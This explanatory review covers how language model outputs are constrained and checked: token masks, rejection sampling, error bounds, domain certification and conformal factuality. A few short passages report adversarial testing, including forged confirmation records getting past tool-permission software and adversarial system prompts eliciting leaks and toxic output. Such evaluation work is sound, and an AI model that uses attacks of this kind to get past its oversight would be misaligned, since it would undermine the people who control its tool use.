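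NADO has no mask, so it doesn't guarantee that the output meets the constraint. On a task that required certain words in a sentence, it raised the share of required words that appeared from 87.0% to 97.1%. InsNet, a competing system that starts from the required words and fills in text around them, included all of them, but its BLEU score was 18.7 compared with NADO's 30.8. When Meng and colleagues applied NADO to Spanish–English translation, the average score from a formality classifier rose from 0.45 to 0.54. Some of the increase came from removing words like "uh" and "gonna".

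Park and colleagues introduced another method, ASAp, in 2024. Like a plain mask, it starts by assuming that every allowed token leads to a valid text. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that it then subtracts the probability of each dead end it finds, so its estimate of $R$ starts too high and falls towards the true value. In the five-digit example, generating 00000 once is enough to correct the estimate. Along the way, the decoder finds the dead ends 01, 001, 0001 and 00001, which account for 15/16 of the probability after a first 0, so the estimate drops to 1/16.

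Real grammars have many more dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that ASAp reaches the exact distribution in the limit but has to discover every error separately, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the text's length.

Özgü and colleagues avoid this search with SHIM, which learns $R$ once per grammar. They generate 1,000 texts without a mask and record whether each one is valid. A small statistical model then learns to predict validity from the candidate token and the state of the parser, which the masking software already tracks. SHIM reweights only tokens that the mask allows, so the mask's guarantee still holds.

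They tested it with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas. The divergence column gives the average across those grammars. For comparison, plain masking in the five-digit example is 0.47 nats from the ideal.

| Method | Divergence from the ideal (nats) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mask (SynCode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
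| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

The simpler version of SHIM was even faster than the plain mask, probably because it avoids beginnings that force the model into long endings. ASAp did poorly, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, long before it could converge. More samples would have made it even slower, though. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes to produce one text, while SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds. SHIM came closer to the ideal than the plain mask on most of the four database queries, but on one the plain mask was clearly better.

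These divergences measure how well a method preserves the model's relative probabilities, which can favor wrong outputs. Tuccio and colleagues drew ten masked samples per input and chose among them with and without a correction for the mask's distortion. The correction raised scores on two tasks by 1.2 and 2.3 points. On the third, translating English into a written notation for sign language, it lowered BLEU from 34.6 to 30.2.

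### Valid programs that do the wrong thing

Biagiola and colleagues found a case where masking made programs worse. They gave six models two sets of programming tasks and ran tests on the finished code. The mask enforced TypeScript's syntax and types but didn't support every feature of the language. For example, it rejected calls to functions defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows.

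One task was to count even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same backwards. Without the mask, Gemma 2 2B called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it at the end. With the mask, it wrote `is`, but the mask blocked the rest of the name because the function wasn't defined yet. The model completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled without errors but counted the wrong thing. In other runs, the forced word made the model loop until it reached the limit.

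This feature was fairly common. The mask would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that the same model wrote without it. On the same benchmark, with little randomness in the sampling, 82.3% of Qwen2.5-32B's programs passed all their tests without the mask and 72.3% did with it. Unmasked decoding also scored higher in every other comparison, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in two of them, both at the highest randomness setting.

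To check that the missing features were the cause, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, where they could enforce the complete grammar and then remove one feature at a time. The table shows the share of files that matched the reference exactly.

| Rule enforced | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
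| Same, but no comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Same, but no optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Same, but no space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because it made the most syntax errors on its own. The largest made almost none, so it gained little. But forbidding one space that doesn't affect a TOML file's meaning made the largest model's output almost useless, and it usually ran until the time limit. This is probably because models almost always put a space there, so forbidding it leaves very little probability on the allowed tokens and makes the model continue from text unlike anything it normally writes.

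Using a mask to tidy up a format can be risky, even if every text the mask allows is correct. A developer can test for this risk beforehand by running the model without the mask and counting how many good outputs the mask would have rejected.

Training the model on the mask's rules also helps. When Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-32B for programs that the TypeScript mask accepts, its score with the mask rose from 72.3% to 77.6%. It still scored higher without the mask, at 82.0%.

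### Do constraints make answers worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that language models reason less well when they have to put their reasoning into a format such as JSON. Either the decoding mask or the prompt could be the cause, because developers who use a mask normally also ask for the format in the prompt. Many researchers attributed the effect to the mask.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran the same prompts with and without a mask to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles in four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by 1.6. Thirty-nine combinations of model, task and format showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it without the mask.

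Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy. Some closed models lost none. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than with free text. GPT-5.4 nano was also fine with enforced JSON, but enforcing XML, another data format, lowered its mathematics accuracy by 59 points. Asking for XML without the mask lowered it by less than 3 points.

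Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and prove that under certain conditions a mask can't reduce accuracy. They hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed and apply the mask only to the final answer. If the mask allows the correct answer $y^*$, its probability under the mask is

$$q(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \ge p(y^*)$$

because no $Z$ is greater than 1. This is the formula behind the distortion. In the five-digit example, 10000 falls short of its fair share of 1/17, but its probability is still the 1/32 it had before.

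The proof counts an answer as wrong if it isn't in the required format, so masking can't lower the score by blocking a correct answer in plain prose. Lee and colleagues tried to find the answer in the text even if the format was broken, which may be part of the reason they measured a small loss from masking and Nguyen and colleagues didn't. The proof's scoring rule fits a program that can read only JSON, while the test by Lee and colleagues is closer to a person reading the reply.

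Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of four names, so that Anna, Ben, Paul and Kate give "anle". They reused the same written reasoning and constrained only the step that extracts the answer, which had to be exactly four letters. Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of this gain comes from the rule, because it gives the decoder the length of the answer. Rules of this kind helped more than rules about format alone.

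The proof doesn't cover masks on the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", which generally helped but made Qwen3.5-4B 6.6% less accurate on a set of competition problems. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, which may need to write out intermediate steps. A schema pushes those steps into fields designed for software, so the output can fit the schema and still give a wrong answer.

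The proof and the TypeScript results are compatible, because that mask broke the proof's condition that the correct answer must be allowed. It blocked many correct programs, and the model was often unable to write the ones that remained.

Tuccio and colleagues show that outputs can satisfy a grammar and still leave much room for improvement. Their method, GrammarRL, trains a model on outputs it generates under the grammar mask, without any correct answers. It rewards an output if the original model, without the mask, assigns it a high probability given the input, and if that same model can reconstruct the input from it. Without the second reward, training tends to favour generic outputs that drop information.

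They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the sign-language task, on sorting scientific abstracts by subject and on finding names in text. Scores were on average 9.8 points higher than with greedy decoding under the same grammar. The largest gain was on sign language, where the smallest model's BLEU rose from 34.2 to 57.0. Both versions followed the grammar, so a format check would not have distinguished them.

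This shows that a model can learn to make better use of the texts a grammar allows. It doesn't show that the mask had made the original answers worse, because Tuccio and colleagues didn't test the models without it. The training is specific to one grammar, so a developer who changes the rules has to repeat it. It also isn't always the best option. On finding names, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 with a beam search of width 3, while the trained one scored 78.7 with greedy decoding.

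## Which properties can be guaranteed by checking the output?

A token mask controls a text while the model writes it. A developer can also let the model finish, test the output, and withhold it if it fails. How much this test can guarantee depends on what is needed to determine whether a text has the required property.

| What decides it | Examples | What a control token offers | What a hard constraint offers | What a check on the finished text offers |
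|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program, exactly | Required words, length, JSON schema | More outputs comply | Every finished text complies | Every returned text complies |
| A classifier or a person | Politeness, toxicity, topic | More outputs comply | Only a stand-in, such as a ban on certain words | Fewer failures, depending on the checker's mistakes |
| The world | Truth, whether code does its job | A change in style or caution | Only the form of the answer | Fewer errors of the kind that the evidence or tests can expose |
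| The process behind the text | Whether the model reasoned | More or less visible reasoning | An empty reasoning block | Proof of visible reasoning, but not of its absence |

The row a property belongs in depends partly on how the user defines it. If "polite" means "passes the pronoun rules of Sennrich and colleagues", a program can decide it exactly. Mathematics can also move up the table if the proofs are written formally, so that a program can check them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) contrast unit tests, which run code on a few examples and can miss bugs, with proof checkers, which accept only correct proofs. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

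Wadhwa and colleagues note that no program can decide, for every piece of code, whether it is secure, so any automatic security checker will sometimes be wrong or fail to give a verdict.

For the last row, the evidence has to come from the computation itself. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a way to prove that a provider ran a language model as stated. The provider commits to the values at the boundaries between chunks of the computation, then proves that it computed a random sample of the chunks correctly. A model with 70 billion parameters had 163 chunks, and the procedure always checked two and picked three of the other 161 at random. If one of those 161 was incorrect, the chance of catching it was 3/161, or 1.9%. If 80 were incorrect, the chance of catching at least one would be 87%. Even a proof of every chunk would only establish which calculation took place, and someone would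 still have to decide whether it amounts to reasoning.

### Test, retry or return nothing

*Rejection sampling* combines a control token with a check:

1. Generate a text with the control token in place.
2. Run the checker on it.
3. If it passes, return it. If it fails, discard it and try again.
4. After a set number of failures, return nothing.

If the checker is exact, every text the system returns complies, regardless of the prompt or the quality of the model. The accepted texts also keep the relative probabilities the model gave them, which masking distorts. But the system may return no text. Özgü and colleagues say that rejection sampling with a fixed budget gives no formal guarantee of compliance, which is true if the system must always answer.

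If each attempt to translate a sentence has an independent 4% chance of failing, three attempts will all fail for about one sentence in 16,000. But an average failure rate of 4% could also mean that 4% of sentences fail every time and the rest never do, in which case retrying never produces a translation for the sentences that fail.

Let $\pi$ be the failure rate on a particular input. The share of inputs with no valid output after $k$ attempts is the average of $\pi^k$, and

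$$\mathbb{E}[\pi^k] \ge (\mathbb{E}[\pi])^k$$

The two sides are equal for $k \ge 2$ only if every input has the same failure rate. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, measured the gap on a model that turns English sentences into graphs of their meaning, using an exact program to check whether each graph was well formed. After training on 600 sentences, the model produced no valid graph in eight attempts for 10.2% of the test sentences, 13 times the share expected if all sentences were equally hard. After training on about 9,000 sentences, only 0.4% had no valid graph.

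More attempts may reduce the share of unanswered inputs only slowly. If failures were equally likely on every input, doubling the attempts would square that share, turning 10% into 1%. In Zhang's statistical model of uneven failures, doubling the attempts eventually only divides the share by a constant. Zhang's alternative decoder always keeps a verified way to finish within the length limit, and it produced a valid graph for every test sentence.

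### When the checker makes mistakes

Most attributes have no exact checker. Let $r$ be the share of raw outputs that are bad, $f$ the share of bad texts that the checker passes, and $t$ the share of good texts that it passes. A single attempt can end in three ways:

- It produces a bad text that passes, with probability $rf$.
- It produces a good text that passes, with probability $(1-r)t$.
- It produces a text that fails the check, and the system tries again.

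If every attempt has the same probabilities, retrying doesn't change the balance between the first two outcomes. The share of returned texts that are bad is therefore

$$q = \frac{rf}{rf + (1-r)t}$$

If a polite token fails 4% of the time, and a checker passes 10% of bad texts and 95% of good ones, then the share of accepted texts that are bad is $q$ = 0.004/(0.004 + 0.912), or about 0.4%. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the same formula for software that retries each step of a task until a checker accepts it. They also show that the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance of passing, which is 1.09 in this example. Capping the number of attempts doesn't change $q$, because the cap affects only how often the system returns nothing.

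The same checker is much less useful on inputs where the model usually fails:

| Raw failure rate | Bad texts among those returned | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 49% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 91% | 9.2 |

This also makes the average misleading. Suppose 90% of inputs never fail and 10% fail 40% of the time, which again averages 4%. The hard inputs then return bad texts 6.6% of the time, so the overall rate is 0.66%, which is 1.5 times what the formula gives for the average. Zhao and colleagues found such variation when they had GPT-6 Astra work through chains of arithmetic steps. Its error rate differed sharply from one point in a chain to another.

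The checker multiplies the odds of a bad text by $f/t$, here about 0.105. A second checker with the same accuracy would multiply them by 0.105 again if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In a film scene of 50 lines, the chance that every line is polite rises from 13% with the token alone to 80% with one checker and 98% with two independent checkers. Running the same deterministic classifier twice adds nothing, because it returns the same result both times.

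If the same rules label the training data and filter the output, $f$ is close to 1 for the mistakes the network learned from those rules, however well the rules perform elsewhere.

Stroebl and colleagues studied this problem in code by having models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming tasks. They used the tasks' ordinary unit tests as the checker, then ran a much larger set of tests to find which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Some of these models would not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts.

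The formula predicts a pattern like this even if the tests are equally good at catching every model's mistakes, because a weaker model has a higher $r$. It also suggests that a program that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong, since tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. If the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a right one, the best number for some weak models was zero.

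Rejecting good texts is less dangerous, but it can make the system useless. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checkers that language models had written for agents' tasks. For each model, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every result they were given. In one batch, about a third of the 222 checkers did this. An average $t$ of two thirds can therefore mean that retrying works perfectly on two out of three tasks and never on the other.

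### What a clean test run supports

Suppose a developer draws $n$ inputs at random, runs the whole system once on each, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials the limit is just under 1%, because a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. With one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Supporting the film translator's target of one failure in a thousand lines would take about 3,000 clean lines.

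*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that gives both a lower and an upper limit. This version splits the 5% between the two limits, so 300 clean trials give an upper limit of 1.2%.

The trials need a more reliable judge than the filter. The filter's own checker would find no failures in any number of trials, because it has already removed every text it would reject.

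The limit also applies only to inputs from the source the developer sampled. If the developer tested the translation service's uneven token on 300 business letters, every trial would succeed. That result would support a failure rate under 1% for business letters, but the token would still fail on 35% of chats.

Random testing is less reliable against deliberate attacks. If one input in 10,000 always causes a failure, 300 random trials will miss all such inputs 97% of the time. The failure rate is still under 1% for inputs drawn at random, but an attacker who finds one of these inputs can send it every time. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes software that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. The software blocked every unauthorised request in the original evaluation, but when attackers could forge 10% of the confirmation records it relied on, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

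Wadhwa and colleagues sampled attacks by wrapping the same requests in adversarial system prompts. They computed strict bounds on each model's responses, checking for leaked private data, insecure code and toxicity. For all five open models and all three tasks, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these prompts were risky, meaning that the chance of a bad response was above a set threshold. This result applies only to this collection of attacks, and a new kind of attack could succeed more or less often.

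Test results depend on sampling settings as well as inputs. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one fixed prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 but four at 1.0, so finding none at 0.7 would have been weak evidence that there would be none at 1.0.

One method finds failures too rare for sampling by pushing the model's internal activity towards harmful responses and collecting the ones that appear. It then adds up the probability of each under the original, unmodified model. The total is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of harm, as judged by the chosen checker, because any missed responses could only increase it. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that a lower limit can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

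### A limit that holds for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the probability that a system meant to stay on one subject will give any particular off-topic response, whatever the prompt. The method, VALID, is a form of rejection sampling with two language models. The main model $L$ is a capable general one. The guide model $G$ is small and trained only on text about the permitted subject, such as medicine.

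The main model writes a response $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$. VALID returns it only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the developer sets. After $T$ rejected attempts, it abstains. The resulting system $M$ obeys

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The bound holds because the system returns only responses that pass the test, and for those $L(y \mid x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Making $T$ attempts makes a response at most $T$ times as likely. An attacker's prompt can make the main model very likely to write about tax fraud, but it can't change the probability the guide assigns to the text, because the guide doesn't receive the prompt.

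As an invented example, suppose $k$ is 5, $T$ is 1 and a response has 50 tokens. If the response explains tax fraud and the guide gives each token a probability of 1/256 on average, the limit is $2^{250} \times 2^{-400}$, or about $10^{-45}$. If the response is medical and the guide gives each token 1/16 on average, the limit is above 1 and so restricts nothing.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set the threshold so that it wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. The limit was then below $10^{-10}$ for 95% of the off-topic texts.

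With tighter limits, the system gives fewer good answers. On a benchmark of research questions, the medical system scored 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a limit of $10^{-5}$ on every off-topic text in the test set, and 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$.

These limits apply to one text at a time. They don't give the overall chance that the system goes off topic, because there are vastly more than $10^{10}$ possible off-topic texts and their probabilities add up. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this sum, so they certify the worst case in a finite set of examples.

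Because the guide model does not see the prompt, a tax adviser built with VALID might answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, since that is a good answer to a question about tax returns. A small guide model also cannot reliably tell a correct medical answer from a similar one that says the opposite, so the certificate covers an answer's subject but not its accuracy.

### Removing doubtful claims

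For accuracy, the best-known formal method deletes parts of an answer until the rest is probably right. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it from *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses past cases to decide how cautious to be with the next one. It works like this:

1. Split an answer into separate claims, and score each for how likely it is to be true. One way is to generate five more answers and count how many contain the claim.
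2. Do this for a set of calibration questions and have people judge every claim. For each question, find the lowest cut-off score that would remove all the false claims.
3. Choose a cut-off high enough for the desired share of the calibration questions.
4. For a new question, delete every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off and join up the rest.

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the method sorts their 99 cut-offs and takes the 90th smallest. The right cut-off for the new question is unknown, but if the question comes from the same source as the others, its cut-off is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. The chosen cut-off therefore has a 90% chance of being high enough, in which case every remaining claim is correct. This holds even if the scores are inaccurate, though the method then deletes more true claims.

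Mohri and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. Removing roughly half the claims from short biographies raised the share of answers without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. For questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. In one case, GPT-4 listed four people named John Estes, and the filtered answer kept only the blues guitarist, with his years of birth and death.

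The 90% is an average over both questions and possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into halves for calibration and testing, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer who calibrates once on so few questions could easily fall well below the target. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

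An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a system can meet its target by returning very little. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happens often at high targets, even when the model has a reference text containing the answer. For this reason, the paper also reports how many answers still contain a claim and how many contain enough to answer the question.

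They also broke the assumption that the new questions resemble the calibration ones. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and tested on claims written by Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought accuracy back to the target but left many more answers empty, and in practice a developer wouldn't know how many to add.

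Deleting claims separately also works better for biographies than for arguments, because one step of an argument may depend on another. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore extends the method to reasoning.

Other successors offer the same basic guarantee. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) builds on the same steps of splitting, scoring and filtering. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) covers both long answers and multiple-choice questions, and the guarantee it states again holds on average over questions.

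The single cut-off worked less well for hard prompts than for easy ones, so Ye and colleagues replace it with one that depends on measurable features of the prompt. This made the results more reliable within groups of similar prompts, and often gave a better balance between including a correct answer and keeping the set of answers small. The method can't correct for differences that those features miss, so prompts that cause trouble get the same cut-off as the others if their features are the same.

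## Is "control" the right word?

Sennrich and colleagues put the word "controlling" in the title of their politeness study, although 3% of the translations with the polite token came out informal. Someone could object to the word like this:

1. To control a property of a text is to be able to fix it.
2. A control token only shifts the probability that the text has the property.
3. So a control token doesn't control the property.

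Within the model, a control token only shifts probabilities, because the softmax gives every text a nonzero probability. But a complete system also has a decoder, and a greedy decoder makes the output deterministic, so for each sentence the token either changes the form of address or doesn't. This hardly helps the user, who can't tell beforehand which sentences the token will affect. Whether "control" is the right word therefore depends on whether it means being able to fix the property every time.

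### Control in degrees

People usually mean less than that by "control." A driver controls a car that occasionally skids, and a thermostat controls a room's temperature even though it drifts slightly around the setting. *The contours of control* (Shepherd, 2013) defines a person's degree of control as their success rate over a large and well-chosen set of circumstances. In one example, Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye, hitting it 11 times and landing within five inches of it 82 times. His control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.82 for landing within five inches. By this definition, the politeness token's 86% match rate is the degree of control held by the person who sets the token.

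A single success is weak evidence of control. Shepherd also describes Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie's intention caused the swing, but he would have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher. The evidence that Keskar and colleagues offered for CTRL has the same weakness, because sample texts that match their codes show that a code can work but not how often it does.

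In a poster, the philosopher Kearns says that a person controls an outcome to degree N if their intention causes it in the normal way and makes it probable to degree N. Kearns also distinguishes how reliably someone produces a result from how finely they can adjust it. A token with two settings gives only coarse control over politeness, however reliable it is.

Factory engineers use another definition, which Pyzdek's *Statistical process control* quotes from Walter Shewhart's work of 1931. A phenomenon is controlled when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary. A factory where 3% of the light bulbs are faulty every week meets this definition, but one where the share jumps unpredictably between 0% and 20% doesn't. This differs from setting an attribute, because nobody has to be able to choose the outcome. But the definition requires a stable failure rate, which many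 tokens lack. The target-language tokens, for example, failed far more often on some language pairs than on others.

Causing something is different from controlling it. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) illustrates the difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell's path but can't correct it after firing, while a drone pilot can keep correcting. A thermostat also makes corrections, by measuring the temperature and responding to it. With a control token alone, nothing has to compare the finished text with the request. A checker that rejects bad outputs and triggers another attempt adds that comparison.

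So the first premise is too strong, but a weaker objection still holds. If control is a success rate over some set of circumstances, the claim "this token controls politeness" is incomplete without the rate and the circumstances.

### Reachable, controllable and calibrated

Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and other automatic controls, has more exact definitions. Cheng and colleagues apply them to generative models. The start $x_0$ is the text before the user intervenes, $u$ is an input from the allowed set $U$, and $y$ is the measured value of the attribute.

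- A value is **reachable** from a given start if some input produces it. The reachable values are $R(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{some } u \in U \text{ produces } y \text{ from } x_0\,\}$.
- A system is **controllable** over a set of values if all of them are reachable from every start.
- A system is **calibrated** if requesting a value yields that value.

Take an invented writing tool with three formality settings, which always gives these results:

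| Requested formality | Result after "Hi!" | Result after "Dear Sir" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Medium | High |
| Medium | High | Low |
| High | Low | Medium |

Every formality level appears in both columns, so the tool is controllable over all three. Yet no request produces the level the user asked for, and a user who learns which request produces which level after "Hi!" will get the wrong levels after "Dear Sir". If the tool wrote only highly formal text after "Dear Sir", low formality would still be reachable from "Hi!", but the tool would no longer be controllable.

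Perfect calibration implies controllability, because if a request always works, the requested value can be reached from every starting point. Good average performance isn't enough. When Cheng and colleagues asked SmolLM3-3B for even or odd numbers, it was usually right but still not controllable, presumably because it never produced one of the two kinds from some starting points.

A single sentence shows that the politeness token lacks controllability under the strict definition. The translation of "You foolish boy" was informal with either token and with none, so a polite translation wasn't reachable. Under random sampling, the definition is far too easy to meet, because every text has a positive probability and so every value is reachable even with a token that does nothing.

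### Testing controllability by sampling

Cheng and colleagues therefore ignore any outcome with a probability below a threshold $p$. They divide the range of values into $N$ bins, draw $m$ random inputs and record which bins the results fall into. The chance that all $m$ results miss a particular bin is at most $(1-p)^m$ if the bin's probability is at least $p$. The chance of missing any such bin is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, they need

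$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

and at least as many draws as bins. With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, this takes 104 draws. The calculation needs no knowledge of how the model works.

To estimate controllability, they repeat the procedure from many random starts and keep only the bins reached from all of them. With their settings, this takes about 60 starts and just over 200 draws from each. They can then be 95% confident that, apart from a small allowed error, the bins they kept are reachable from at least 90% of starts.

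This makes "not fully controllable" a harsh verdict. A bin reachable from 95% of starts would survive 60 of them only about 5% of the time, so one awkward start can eliminate it. (The paper states that its estimate never leaves out a bin that enough starts can reach, but keeping only the bins common to every start can do exactly that.)

In the main experiment, another model wrote conversation openings. The researchers then asked the model being tested for a story with a formality level drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a classifier scored the story's formality. If the score did not match the requested level, the model received an automatic reply with both levels and an instruction to try again, for up to five turns.

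Without examples, none of the three models tested was fully controllable within five turns, and all tended to write too formally. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B didn't.

Qwen3-4B relied heavily on the examples, tending to pick the one closest to the requested level and change a few words. Asked for 25.65% formality, it first wrote a complaint about the weather that scored 12.27%, then one that scored 25.24%. Asked for 96.31%, it kept scoring above 99% with instructions to proceed to the designated location "at once", then "immediately", then "without delay", and then "at once" again.

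Larger models reached more levels, but their calibration improved little beyond a certain size. Without examples, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, while random outputs would miss by 0.33. A model that ignored the request and always wrote at a level of 0.5 would also miss by 0.25, so the average error alone doesn't show that the Qwen3 model responded to requests, but the correlation between requests and results does.

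Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Gemma3-4B was fully controllable for formality but not for even and odd numbers. When asked for a sentence with a certain average word length, Gemma3-4B reached 61% of the range. Qwen3-4B reached only 7%, partly because it defaulted to stock sentences about quick brown foxes.

Two image models, FLUX-s and SDXL, provided a real case of the mislabelled settings in the table. They were controllable, because they covered the full range of colour saturation, but almost completely uncalibrated, because the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

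The sampling guarantee holds only for the chosen inputs, starts and scorer. A better prompt might reach levels these prompts missed, and a different formality classifier might give different results. The guarantee also allows a value to be unreachable from up to a tenth of starts. With a threshold of 5%, it doesn't cover rare outcomes, including the one-in-a-thousand failures that would worry the film translator. Finally, it concerns only whether a working input exists, so the user still has to find one.

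### What a model can produce and what users can get

Finding the right input can be the hard part. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split a user's disappointment into two gaps:

$$r_{\text{ideal}} - r_{\text{got}} = (r_{\text{ideal}} - r_{\text{model}}) + (r_{\text{model}} - r_{\text{got}})$$

Here $r_{\text{ideal}}$ is the value to the user of the best possible output, $r_{\text{model}}$ is the value of the best output the model can produce, and $r_{\text{got}}$ is the value of the output the user gets. If a headline writer would rate these outputs 10, 9 and 5, the writer loses 1 point because the model's abilities are limited and 4 because it is hard to steer. They call the first gap the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap.

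One study measured steerability separately from what a model can produce by asking people to make a model reproduce one of its own outputs. Because the model had already produced the target, any failure came from steering. In a test of ten image models, 277 people had five attempts at each image. Other people judged 60% of the results unsatisfactory, and the fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time. A language model that reworded each person's first prompt without seeing the target achieved about half the improvement that people did.

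In a smaller test, people prompted five language models from 2024 to rewrite news headlines to match a target. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results. This task was harder than setting an attribute, because people had to match a particular headline and couldn't use its new words in their prompts.

People improved more than twice as much when they could choose between variations of an image instead of rewriting their prompt, and the software had learned which variations to offer. Poor control may therefore come from the input method as much as from the model.

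High steerability isn't enough by itself either. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model with only one possible output is perfectly steerable by their measure, like the translator that answers every request with the same polite sentence.

### What else changes

Someone who asks for harder vocabulary usually wants the rest of the text to stay as it was. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treat each text as a point, with coordinates from 0 to 1 for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They treat a request as a movement from one point to another and measure two kinds of error. *Miscalibration* is moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction. *Orthogonality* is the proportion of the text's movement that is at right angles to that direction.

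Suppose a user asks to raise the difficulty by 0.4 and leave everything else alone (the numbers are invented). The model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.3. The miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The orthogonality is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.71$$

A checker that tested only whether the text had become harder would record a success.

Real models did about as badly as this on 2,048 rewriting requests. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of the models given a single attempt, at 0.718, which means its typical rewrite moved slightly more sideways than in the requested direction. Larger models were better at moving the right distance but hardly better at avoiding side effects.

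Requests to make a text harder also made it more formal. Hard texts are often formal, but a text can score high on one measure and not the other, because the difficulty score depends on the length of words and sentences and the formality score on parts of speech. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.535 on requests that went against this pattern, such as "harder but less formal", compared with 0.404 on requests that followed it.

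Telling models not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one helped, but slowly. Reinforcement learning on two of the attributes cut the average error of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's orthogonality score looks better than it should because the model copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but ignores the request.

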